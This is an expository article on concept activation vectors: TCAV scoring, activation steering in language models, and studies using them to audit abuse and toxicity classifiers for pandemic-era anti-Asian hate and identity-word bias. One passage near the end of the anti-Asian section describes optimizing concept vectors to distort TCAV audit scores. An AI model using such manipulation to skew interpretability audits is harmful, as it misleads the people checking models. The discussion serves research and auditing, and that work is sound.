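# Concept activation vectors in language models: detecting, steering and attacking safety behavior

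## What a concept activation vector is and how it is used in a language model

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept a person can name, such as stripes in a photograph or hostility in a comment. An analyst finds it by comparing the network's activations on examples of the concept with those on other examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs for image classifiers, along with a method for using them called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Researchers have since applied CAVs to text classifiers and to models that generate text. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists several later uses, including adding or subtracting a concept vector while a model runs to guide the text it generates or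 to control traits such as honesty and sentiment.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using the network's trained parameters, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the resulting list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. An activation with m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, so we can describe the distance and direction from one activation to another.

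The individual numbers in the list may not mean anything to a person. The hypothesis behind concept vectors is that a concept may still correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many of the numbers. Kim and colleagues were encouraged by earlier work in which simple linear classifiers had found meaningful directions of this kind.

An image classifier can be treated as having one activation per layer for the whole picture, but a language model computes a separate activation for each token at each layer. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model receives as input. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 640 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. The layers mix information between tokens, so the activation at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

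### Stripes and zebras

An analyst might want to know whether a network that recognizes zebras relies on stripes. Let f(x) be the activation of photograph x at the chosen layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for the class "zebra".

The analyst collects a set of photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The concept does not have to be one of the network's own classes, and the sets can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's boundary is flat and has the equation w·e + b = 0, where e is a point in the space of activations. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and, with the right sign, points to the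 striped side. Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector v, which is the concept activation vector for stripes at that layer. The analyst has to compute a separate vector for any other layer.

Next come the zebra photographs. For each one the analyst computes how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny distance toward stripes:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x))·v

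The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the activation, and its dot product with the concept vector v is the directional derivative S(x). Li explains in *Detecting Concepts* that S(x) is positive when the angle between the gradient and the concept vector is under 90 degrees and negative when it is over. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x). A TCAV score of 0.8 means that moving the activation slightly toward stripes raises the zebra score for 80% of the photographs.

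A linear classifier always returns some direction, even when the "concept" photographs are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5. Random directions should average 0.5 because reversing a vector reverses the sign of every S(x), so a random direction that scores 0.9 has an equally likely opposite that scores 0.1. They also used a stricter significance threshold to account for testing multiple hypotheses.

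Later users often compare concept vectors directly with random ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained 30 vectors per concept, trained others to separate one set of random images from another, and required the two groups of scores to differ at p < 0.01. Li describes a small test of this kind on Inception V3, a standard image network, with 50 images per set and ten random sets. For the zebra class, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed and "dotted" did not. A passing score differs reproducibly from chance, but the effect may be small, because with hundreds of runs a score only slightly above 0.5 can pass.

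Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores track what a network relies on. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, printed a caption on each, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong at different rates. A network that keeps its accuracy on pictures without captions must be using the image. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the image, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, reliance on the image grew as the captions were wrong more often, and so did the score for the image concept. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, picked the more important concept 52% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence for TCAV, though it comes from one artificial dataset with two sharply different concepts.

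A layer with just two numbers is enough to show the calculation. Two striped photographs give activations (2, 8) and (8, 0), and two random ones give (−2, 5) and (4, −3). The widest gap between the two sets runs along (4, 3), so a classifier that maximizes the gap returns that vector divided by its length of 5, which is v = (0.8, 0.6). Along v, both striped photographs measure 6.4 and both random ones measure 1.4.

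If the zebra score is h(a₁, a₂) = 4a₁ − ½a₁² + a₂, its gradient is (4 − a₁, 1), which gives S = 0.8(4 − a₁) + 0.6 = 3.8 − 0.8a₁. Five zebra photographs with a₁ equal to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 have S equal to 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 and −1.0. Four of the five values of S are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8.

If we replace v with an arbitrary direction, (0, 1), S is 1 for every photograph and the score is 1.0. The opposite direction, (0, −1), scores 0. This happens because a₂ enters h linearly, so the slope of h with respect to a₂ is the same for every input. A single arbitrary vector can therefore get an extreme score, which is why the repeated runs matter. Nicolson and colleagues point out that in real networks, too, each vector scores exactly 0 or 1 at any layer with no non-linear step after it, and they leave such layers out.

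Counting signs also ignores how large each sensitivity is. The photograph with S = 0.6 counts as much as the one with S = 3.0, even though a slightly different v could make a value near zero negative. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

### Three recipes for the vector

The linear classifier is only one way to get a direction from two sets of examples. With w as the normal of the boundary, its recipe is

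v = w / ‖w‖

The difference in means subtracts the average activation of the contrasting examples, μ₋, from the average activation of the concept examples, μ₊:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

There is nothing to train, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which it ran 46 times faster on average than the usual approach. The third common recipe takes matched pairs of examples, computes the difference dᵢ within each pair, and finds the first principal component of those differences, the unit direction along which they are jointly longest:

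v = argmax over ‖u‖ = 1 of Σᵢ (u·dᵢ)²

This formula does not determine the vector's sign, so the analyst has to choose the sign that points toward the concept. The formula also uses the raw differences, whereas some implementations subtract their mean first, which changes what the component captures.

In the miniature example, all three recipes give (0.8, 0.6), because the means are (5, 4) and (1, 1) and both paired differences are (4, 3). Real activations are less regular, so the recipes can give different directions. Without the pairing, the first principal component of all four activations would be (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the concept direction, because the photographs within each set differ from one another more than the two sets do.

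However it is computed, the vector represents a difference between two sets of examples, so it depends on the contrasting examples as much as on the examples of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for clinical features of skin lesions. Their classifiers reached only 50 to 65% accuracy with random images as the contrast, where 50% is guessing, and 60 to 75% with images that experts had labeled as lacking the feature. In text, insults can be contrasted with arbitrary sentences or with polite sentences on the same subject. Using arbitrary sentences risks producing a vector for the subject instead of for insults.

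### Testing and steering

TCAV lets the step ε shrink to zero. Activation steering takes the step: it replaces an activation e with e + εv and lets the network carry on from there. Because S is the slope of the score along v, the two are linked by

h(e + εv) ≈ h(e) + εS for small ε

A positive ε pushes the activation toward the concept, and a negative ε pushes it away. Setting ε = −(e·v) removes the concept direction entirely, because e·v is the amount of v in the activation.

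So a TCAV test is a forecast of what a very gentle steer would do to the score. The forecast gets worse as the steer gets stronger. The next term in the expansion is ½ε²vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h, and it grows with the square of the step. For the zebra photograph at (2, 3), with S = 2.2:

| Steering strength ε | Change forecast by εS | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
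| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | −10 |

At ε = 10, pushing the photograph toward stripes makes the network less likely to answer "zebra". The push moves the photograph from 3.4 to 13.4 along v, more than twice as far out as the striped photographs at 6.4. The examples don't show how the network behaves that far along v.

Many networks also have abrupt changes in slope because they use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At an input of −1 the slope is zero, and adding 0.5 leaves the output at 0, but adding 3 raises it to 2. A test that takes only a small step would miss that effect. Nicolson and colleagues also use the ReLU to show more generally that, if activations can take any value, no fixed vector added after a ReLU reproduces the effect of a fixed vector added before it for all inputs. The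 choice of where in the network to steer therefore matters.

Nicolson and colleagues set the size of the push to a small fraction, typically 1%, of the average length of an activation at that layer, to keep the altered activations within the range that the network normally produces. A push this small was enough for studying the network's responses, but visibly changing the output usually takes a larger one. It is hard to judge how strong a push was from ε alone, without knowing the typical length of the activations.

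Researchers were adding concept vectors to a network's activations before they applied concept vectors to language models. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes a method by Abid and colleagues for debugging image classifiers. For a misclassified image, the method finds a weighted sum of concept vectors that yields the correct class when added to the activation before the last layer. The weights serve as an explanation of the error.

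### From a class score to a stream of text

The procedure needs almost no change for text classifiers, because the network still produces a class score that the analyst can differentiate. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, applies it to a network that classifies film reviews by sentiment, using words such as "amazing" and "great" to represent the concept of a positive adjective.

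At each step, a generative language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Unlike a classifier, it has no output score for a class such as "toxic" or "declines the request". The analyst therefore has to replace the class score h with the score of one particular next token, the probability of one particular reply, or a separate classifier's verdict on the finished text. The classifier's verdict is closest to what people care about, but it depends on the activations through randomly chosen tokens, so there is no simple gradient to compute. In practice, researchers usually steer the model, generate many replies and count how many show the behavior of interest.

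The arithmetic of TCAV still applies to a single generation step. Each candidate token w has a sensitivity S_w, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Steering by a small amount ε therefore changes the log-odds of w against u by about ε(S_w − S_u). If an insult has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a neutral word has −0.5, and the approximation holds up to ε = 2, the odds of the insult over the neutral word rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

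Researchers also have to choose which token positions to use. To read a concept from a prompt, they can take the activation at the last token, average over all tokens, or score each token separately. To steer, they can change the activations at the prompt's tokens, the newly generated tokens, or both. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a change at one token can affect those after it. Two experiments with the same vector, layer and strength can get different results because one alters every token and the other only some.

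Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so steering that flips one early word can change the rest of the reply, even if the steering stops right there. Small harms also add up. If steering raised the chance of a garbled token by one percentage point per step, and the steps were independent, a 200-token reply would have an 87% chance of containing at least one token garbled by the steering. A sensitivity computed for the first token doesn't measure these effects, so researchers have to judge the whole reply, for its fluency as well as for the concept.

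### Readable, used, controllable

Finding a vector for toxicity in a model does not establish that the model's toxicity is under control. That conclusion depends on at least three separate claims, which are easy to overlook.

A concept is readable if a classifier can recover it from the activations of examples outside its training set. Schnoor and colleagues use the classifier's accuracy to judge whether the network encodes the concept at all. High accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The classifier is trained separately, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may have found a correlation between activation and concept that plays no part in the network's computation.

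TCAV is meant to test whether a network uses a concept, meaning that its output depends on the concept. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a network grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2.

A high TCAV score shows that a network's output depends on a direction, but that direction may contain more than the concept it is labeled with. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on drawings of colored shapes in which only triangles could be red, and tested the class "striped triangles". Red got a high TCAV score, though the class isn't defined by color. They explain that the vector for red included part of the vector for triangles, and they argue that the network probably ignored color, because it classified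 every striped triangle in the test set correctly. That argument seems weak to me, because anything red in this data is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence without ever making a mistake.

Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information in them. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which Dai and colleagues suppressed or doubled the activations of neurons they suspected of storing a fact, then measured whether the model still filled in that fact correctly.

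A concept is controllable if changing the activation along its vector changes behavior in the intended way without changing other behavior. In Kim and colleagues' eye-disease study, the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV cannot do this. Even if a model uses a concept, the concept may not be controllable, because the activation may have to change a lot or the vector may also represent other concepts. For example, if a toxicity vector also represents "mentions of a minority group", changing the activation along it could make a model more polite by making it avoid mentioning the group.

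Steering a model's output with a concept vector does not prove that the model normally uses that direction either. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a language model writes, even if that direction plays no part in its normal behavior. Steering experiments therefore need a random vector as a control, much as TCAV uses random photographs. The random vector must have the same length as the concept vector and be added at the same layer and tokens. If it lowers toxicity as much as the toxicity vector does, the concept had little to do with the result.

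## Testing abuse classifiers on pandemic-era anti-Asian hate speech

Websites use abuse classifiers to flag posts for moderators. These classifiers are trained on posts that people have already labeled, so they can become outdated when abusive language changes. COVID-19 brought a rise in anti-Asian racism on social media, along with new words such as "chinavirus". Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, adapted TCAV to text to find out which kinds of this new abuse older classifiers recognized. They then extended the method to choose new training data.

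They called an abusive post explicit if a reader who knew nothing about the pandemic would recognize it as abuse from its profanity, insults or rudeness, and implicit otherwise. One of their examples of implicit abuse is "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", which contains no insult.

### What the older classifiers missed

The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that turns a text into activations, with a small output layer that scores the text as abusive or not. One was trained on 43,737 Wikipedia comments (the Wiki classifier) and another on 62,103 tweets (the Founta classifier), all written before the pandemic. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested them on two sets of pandemic tweets, East-Asian Prejudice and COVID-HATE. By their hand labeling, 8% of the abusive tweets in a sample of East-Asian Prejudice were explicit, compared with 85% in COVID-HATE.

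Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive tweet gets a higher abuse score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUC on East-Asian Prejudice (mostly implicit) | AUC on COVID-HATE (mostly explicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Founta | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Wiki, explicit abuse only | 0.58 | 0.71 |
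| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.86 | not tested |

The older classifiers did worse on East-Asian Prejudice, the mostly implicit set, although for Founta the gap is only 0.04. The gap looks much larger at the classifiers' normal cut-off, where Wiki caught 78% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE and 21% of those in East-Asian Prejudice. But the published precision figures imply that Wiki also flagged about 38% of the harmless tweets in COVID-HATE, against 8% in East-Asian Prejudice. Wiki may have caught much of the explicit abuse by flagging rude tweets of any kind. The harmless tweets in both sets can be rude, since they only have to avoid hatred of Asian people.

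Vocabulary matters as well as explicitness. The COVID-HATE classifier was trained on 2,319 mostly explicit tweets but scored 0.86 on the mostly implicit set, far above classifiers trained on about 19 and 27 times as much data. The two pandemic sets share 50 of their 100 most frequent abusive-class words, and about a third of the shared words are specific to the pandemic.

### Adapting TCAV to text

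To measure sensitivity to a concept, Nejadgholi and colleagues collected 100 example tweets for it. RoBERTa turns each tweet into an activation r of 768 numbers, which they read at a special token at the start of the text. They picked five of the 100 examples at random and averaged their activations:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

They repeated this 1,000 times to get 1,000 vectors per concept. For each vector they computed the TCAV score, here the share of 2,000 random tweets with a positive sensitivity. Standard TCAV uses inputs from the class under study, but they found that the choice of inputs made little difference here. The mean scores were:

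| Classifier | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse (East-Asian Prejudice) | Implicit abuse (COVID-HATE) | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| COVID-HATE | not tested | 0.35 | not tested | 0.21 |

Two control concepts, random tweets and neutral tweets about COVID-19, scored 0.00 with every classifier.

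Nejadgholi and colleagues counted a classifier as sensitive to a concept if the concept's mean score differed from that of random tweets at p < 0.001. The two older classifiers were sensitive to explicit anti-Asian abuse but not to implicit abuse from either source. Only the classifier trained on the East-Asian Prejudice dataset was sensitive to all three anti-Asian concepts. The researchers concluded that training data needs to include examples of implicit abuse.

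The middling scores fit this account less well. Wiki's score for implicit abuse depends on where the examples come from, at 0.00 with one set and 0.32 with the other. If the 1,000 vectors were independent, 0.32 would be more than 20 standard errors above zero. But they all reuse the same 100 tweets, and the paper doesn't explain how its test allows for this. The COVID-HATE classifier fits even less well. With a score of 0.35, it counts as insensitive to implicit abuse, yet its AUC on the mostly implicit test set was 0.86.

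### Degree of Explicitness

A platform updating its classifier has to decide which new posts to pay people to label. A common approach is to choose the posts the classifier is least confident about. Nejadgholi and colleagues argued that examples of implicit abuse would improve an older classifier more, since it already recognizes explicit abuse, and they devised a measure called the Degree of Explicitness to find such examples.

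The measure starts from the high TCAV score for explicit abuse. To rate a new tweet, they mixed its activation with those of two explicit examples:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

They repeated this with many pairs of explicit examples and took the mean TCAV score as the tweet's Degree of Explicitness. If the new tweet is explicitly abusive, the score should stay near 1, and if it isn't, the tweet should pull the average away from explicit abuse and lower the score. The measure gave clearly different distributions for explicit and implicit tweets, but the classifier's confidence gave distributions they could not tell apart.

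They then rated all 16,000 training tweets in East-Asian Prejudice, added those with the lowest ratings to the Wikipedia data, and retrained. They did the same with the tweets of lowest confidence, trying between 1,000 and 6,000 tweets each time. These are the best results for each method:

| Tweets added to the Wikipedia data | AUC, East-Asian Prejudice | AUC, COVID-HATE | AUC, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
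| None | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 with lowest Degree of Explicitness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 with lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The gain from 0.64 to 0.81 is large, and performance on the original Wikipedia test did not drop. The figure probably somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers used the East-Asian Prejudice test set to decide how many tweets to add. The gain was 0.04 on COVID-HATE, which they did not use for that decision. The retrained classifier also caught more abuse than the one that learned from low-confidence tweets, but it raised more false alarms. They consider this acceptable where a person checks every flagged post.

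The 3,000 tweets helped more than all 16,000, perhaps partly because the two datasets define harmless posts differently. As Nejadgholi and colleagues point out, a rude tweet that isn't hateful toward Asian people is harmless in East-Asian Prejudice, while a similar comment may count as toxic in the Wikipedia data. The Wiki classifier already got the harmless tweets with a low Degree of Explicitness right, so the measure may have helped partly by leaving out tweets whose labels contradicted the Wikipedia data.

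### What a plain average represents

Nejadgholi and colleagues first tried the usual linear classifier, but the results varied so much with the choice of random tweets that they were not reproducible. Averages gave more stable results.

The problem arises because each activation has 768 numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, so a flat boundary can almost always separate two sets perfectly, even arbitrary ones. Many boundaries separate them equally well, and which one the classifier learns depends on the particular examples. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), all 148 image concepts were perfectly separable on their training examples for this reason. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) simulated two clouds of points in two dimensions and found that the vector from a maximum-margin classifier changed with the random seed, while the difference in means kept pointing in the right direction.

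Lee and colleagues note in their survey that averaging only the concept examples leaves out the random examples. Without that comparison, the average represents everything the abusive tweets have in common, including whatever they share with all other tweets. A difference in means represents what separates abusive tweets from other tweets.

That shared part can be large. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe each activation as a concept part, an offset b that is common to all text, and noise. Averaging removes the noise and leaves

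average ≈ αf + b

where f is the concept direction and α its typical strength. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words closest to each average. All three lists contained "enormous", "massive" and "immense". After they subtracted the average activation on general text, the fantasy list had "enchanted" and "magical" and the sports list had "victorious" and "triumph".

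Neither paper works out what the offset does to a TCAV score, so the rest of this argument is inference. The sensitivity of the abuse score to a plain average is

S = α(∇h·f) + ∇h·b

The second term is the same for every concept. Suppose it equals −3, and the first term is 5 for explicit abuse, 2 for implicit abuse and 0 for neutral tweets about COVID-19. The totals are 2, −1 and −3. TCAV counts only the signs of these totals, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0. Implicit abuse gets the same score as neutral tweets, even though it pushes the classifier toward the abusive class.

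Random directions should average 0.5 in TCAV, but in the published results, averages of random tweets scored 0.00 with every classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues interpreted this as no association between random tweets and abuse. Taken literally, though, a score of 0.00 means that moving toward an average random tweet almost never raised the abuse score, which suggests a negative offset.

The argument can go further, because the paper describes the layer after RoBERTa as linear. If that were exactly true, the abuse score would be h(r) = w·r + c, and the sensitivity to an average of five tweets would be

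S = w·v = average of h(r₁), …, h(r₅), minus c

Apart from the constant c, this is the classifier's average abuse score for the five tweets. The TCAV test would then mostly check whether the classifier already rates the examples as abusive. This would explain why the East-Asian Prejudice classifier scored 0.00 on general hate, since hate toward other groups is labeled harmless in its training data.

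The layer can't have been exactly linear, because every vector would then have scored 0 or 1, and some of the reported standard deviations are too small for that. Most are close to what such scores would produce, though. Wiki's mean of 0.32 for implicit abuse has a standard deviation of 0.44, and the largest possible for that mean is 0.47, so about a third of the vectors must have scored near 1 and most of the rest near 0. Running the classifiers on the same 100 examples would have shown whether TCAV added anything.

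By the same reasoning, a low Degree of Explicitness largely means that the classifier gives a tweet a low abuse score. This matches a check in the paper's appendix, where the classifier was mostly right about harmless tweets with the lowest Degree of Explicitness and mostly wrong about abusive ones. Low confidence instead means that a tweet's score is near the cut-off. Degree of Explicitness may still be useful for choosing training data, but Nejadgholi and colleagues did not report the obvious comparison with simply ranking tweets by their abuse score.

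The offset is the same for explicit and implicit abuse, so the finding that the older classifiers responded more strongly to explicit abuse still stands. But "insensitive" is too strong a word for their response to implicit abuse. If 8% of the abusive tweets in the East-Asian Prejudice test set were explicit, as in the sample, an overall AUC of 0.64 means that Wiki ranked implicit abuse above harmless tweets at least 61% of the time.

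*From Concepts to Components* (2025) still uses a plain average when there is no suitable contrasting dataset, by setting the subtracted mean to zero. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023), from the same group as the 2022 study, returns to linear classifiers.

### How much the vectors vary

Wenkmann and Garreau recently measured the instability that Nejadgholi and colleagues encountered. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew new random examples many times, and summed the variances of the vector's components. They proved that, under mild conditions, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The result applies to vectors computed with linear classifiers as well as with the difference in means.

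Their experiments included a BERT classifier of film reviews and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small model that generates text. With the usual linear classifier, they fitted the variance at an early BERT layer to the curve 4.02/N + 0.121, where N is the number of random examples. On that curve, increasing N from 30 to 300 cuts the variance by a little under half, far short of the tenfold cut expected in theory for large N. The difference in means followed the 1/N rule most closely, and they recommend using it with as many random examples as possible when steering requires a stable vector.

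More random examples cannot remove the variation that comes from the concept examples. For the difference in means, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the covariance as

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of random and concept examples, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how much each kind varies. The averages in the 2022 study have no first term, but each has n₂ = 5. Averaging all 100 examples would have cut the variance of the vector to a twentieth, although it would also have left only one vector per concept to test.

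A TCAV score can vary even when the vector is stable, because sensitivities near zero can still change sign. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the scores often stops falling as N grows. For a later BERT layer, their fitted curve levels off at a variance of 0.0226, or a standard deviation of 0.15, so two runs of the same test could easily give 0.6 and 0.75. They recommend averaging several runs with a modest N, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

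Schnoor and colleagues reach the opposite advice in their paper on α-TCAV, which is to put all the examples into one vector. They can do this because of their graded count, which they calculate as:

score = average over inputs of Φ(κS/τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of an input's sensitivity when the examples are redrawn, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With κ = 1, each term can be read as the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about its sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same mean as an average over s ordinary runs, and its variance is no larger.

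For one input whose true sensitivity is exactly zero, their formulas give these variances:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| One ordinary run, however many examples | 0.25 |
| Average of five ordinary runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.032 |

Splitting the examples across runs makes each run less reliable, which these figures don't reflect. Suppose the true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when all the examples go into one vector. A run with all the examples would then give the correct sign 98% of the time, but each of five smaller runs would do so only 81% of the time, so their average would understate the concept's influence. That seems a good reason to prefer α-TCAV where the normal approximation holds.

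### Choosing the contrast, and what works for text

More examples and a smoother score don't help if the contrasting examples are badly chosen. Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on photographs of birds, using concepts such as a plumage feature. They compared a vector from all the photographs with one that gave each species equal weight, and found that the share of inputs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different example sets produced vectors for the same concept that pointed in quite different directions.

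Someone could exploit the freedom to choose contrasting examples. In 2025, Schnoor and colleagues altered the concept vector in an image classifier to push the sensitivities of chosen classes toward positive or negative values, which changed the TCAV scores. This was a worst case because they optimized for the distortion, and an honest but careless choice of examples may distort the scores much less. Still, a TCAV score in an audit is hard to interpret unless the auditor also publishes the contrasting examples.

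Results on text models directly support some of the remedies. Wenkmann and Garreau's results for the difference in means cover both a text classifier and a generative model. Jorgensen and colleagues tested baseline subtraction on several language models. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it raised average steering accuracy on six simple word tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, though it did not help at every layer. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) treats a concept as a distribution of vectors. In three language models, vectors drawn from near the center of the distribution usually detected the concept at least as well as the individually trained vectors.

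The evidence for α-TCAV comes only from images. Its formula needs only gradients and an estimate of how much the vector varies, so it should also work for a text classifier such as RoBERTa. But α-TCAV would not have removed the offset from the 2022 scores, because smoothing a sensitivity doesn't change what the vector represents.

Harmless tweets from the same conversations would probably be the most informative contrast examples for a concept vector of implicit anti-Asian abuse, so that the vector doesn't just represent the pandemic or China. The East-Asian Prejudice dataset has suitable labels, including criticism of East Asian governments and institutions, discussion of prejudice, and replies that oppose it.

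## Testing whether toxicity classifiers over-rely on negative emotion and identity words

Abuse classifiers can also flag harmless posts because they contain words that are common in abusive ones. "Muslims are grieving" isn't abusive, but it contains a negative emotion word and names a group that people often insult. People use both kinds of word when they write about the discrimination they face, so a classifier that relies too heavily on these words may be especially likely to flag their posts.

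### Sentiment and identity words in one toxicity model

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) tested an open-source RoBERTa classifier whose developers had already tried to reduce its bias against identity groups. They trained it on more than 1.8 million online comments and optimized a metric that combines its overall AUC with AUCs for particular groups. The classifier gives separate scores for general toxicity and for subtypes such as insults, threats and identity attacks.

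The researchers defined their concepts with sentences of the form "They are [adjective]". They picked 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, using a dictionary of words that people had rated for pleasantness. "They" could mean people or computers, so the sentences carry little meaning beyond sentiment. As in the pandemic study, each concept vector was a plain average of activations, this time over 50 of the sentences. The researchers computed 100 vectors per level and tested each on 1,000 random tweets. Separately, they appended the sentences to random tweets and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose.

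| Text used for the concept | TCAV score for Toxicity | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative adjectives | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative adjectives | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral adjectives | 0 | 0.01 |
| Positive adjectives | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive adjectives | 0 | −0.01 |
| Profanity | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0.03 |

This is roughly what a designer would want, since a negative adjective is some evidence of toxicity but not proof. In one example, the classifier gave "I saw these people" a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, and adding "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

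Nejadgholi and colleagues also wanted to show that a TCAV score provides information that the rise in probability doesn't. They mixed very negative and very positive adjectives into one concept. Adding sentences with these adjectives raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as the merely negative adjectives did, but the mixed concept's TCAV score was 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the merely negative adjectives. They concluded that TCAV can distinguish a coherent concept from an incoherent one.

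Averaging alone could explain both numbers. The rise of 0.11 is about halfway between 0.22 and −0.01. A tweet's sensitivity to an average of several vectors is the average of its sensitivities to each vector. If a tweet has a sensitivity of 1 to very negative adjectives and −3 to very positive ones, its sensitivity to an even mixture is −1, so TCAV counts the tweet as zero. The same result would follow even if the classifier had learned both concepts well.

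### What changed when the sentences named a group

The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of seven groups, and with "These people" and "These things" for comparison. These are the TCAV scores for Toxicity:

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
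| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Only negative adjectives pushed the classifier toward Toxicity with "These people", but praise also did so with "Black people" or "Gay people". Other labels had similar problems. Sentences about gay people scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for Sexual Explicit at every level of sentiment, and neutral sentences about women scored 0.98 for Identity Attack. For disabled people, the classifier lost its sensitivity to negative adjectives for both Toxicity and Insult, so it may miss abuse of this group.

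Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded that identity words influence the classifier more than sentiment does. The table supports this for gay people, Black people and Muslims, but it can't show whether the classifier uses sentiment any less for these groups. Suppose that, with "They" as the subject, negative adjectives have a sensitivity of 2 and positive ones −3. If naming a group adds 4 to both, the sensitivities become 6 and 1, and the TCAV scores change from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1, even though sentiment still makes a difference of 5. Because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, it can't distinguish this classifier from one that ignores sentiment whenever the group is named. The rise in probability for each group would have helped, but the study reports it only for "They".

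### Why fair outcomes need not mean fair use of features

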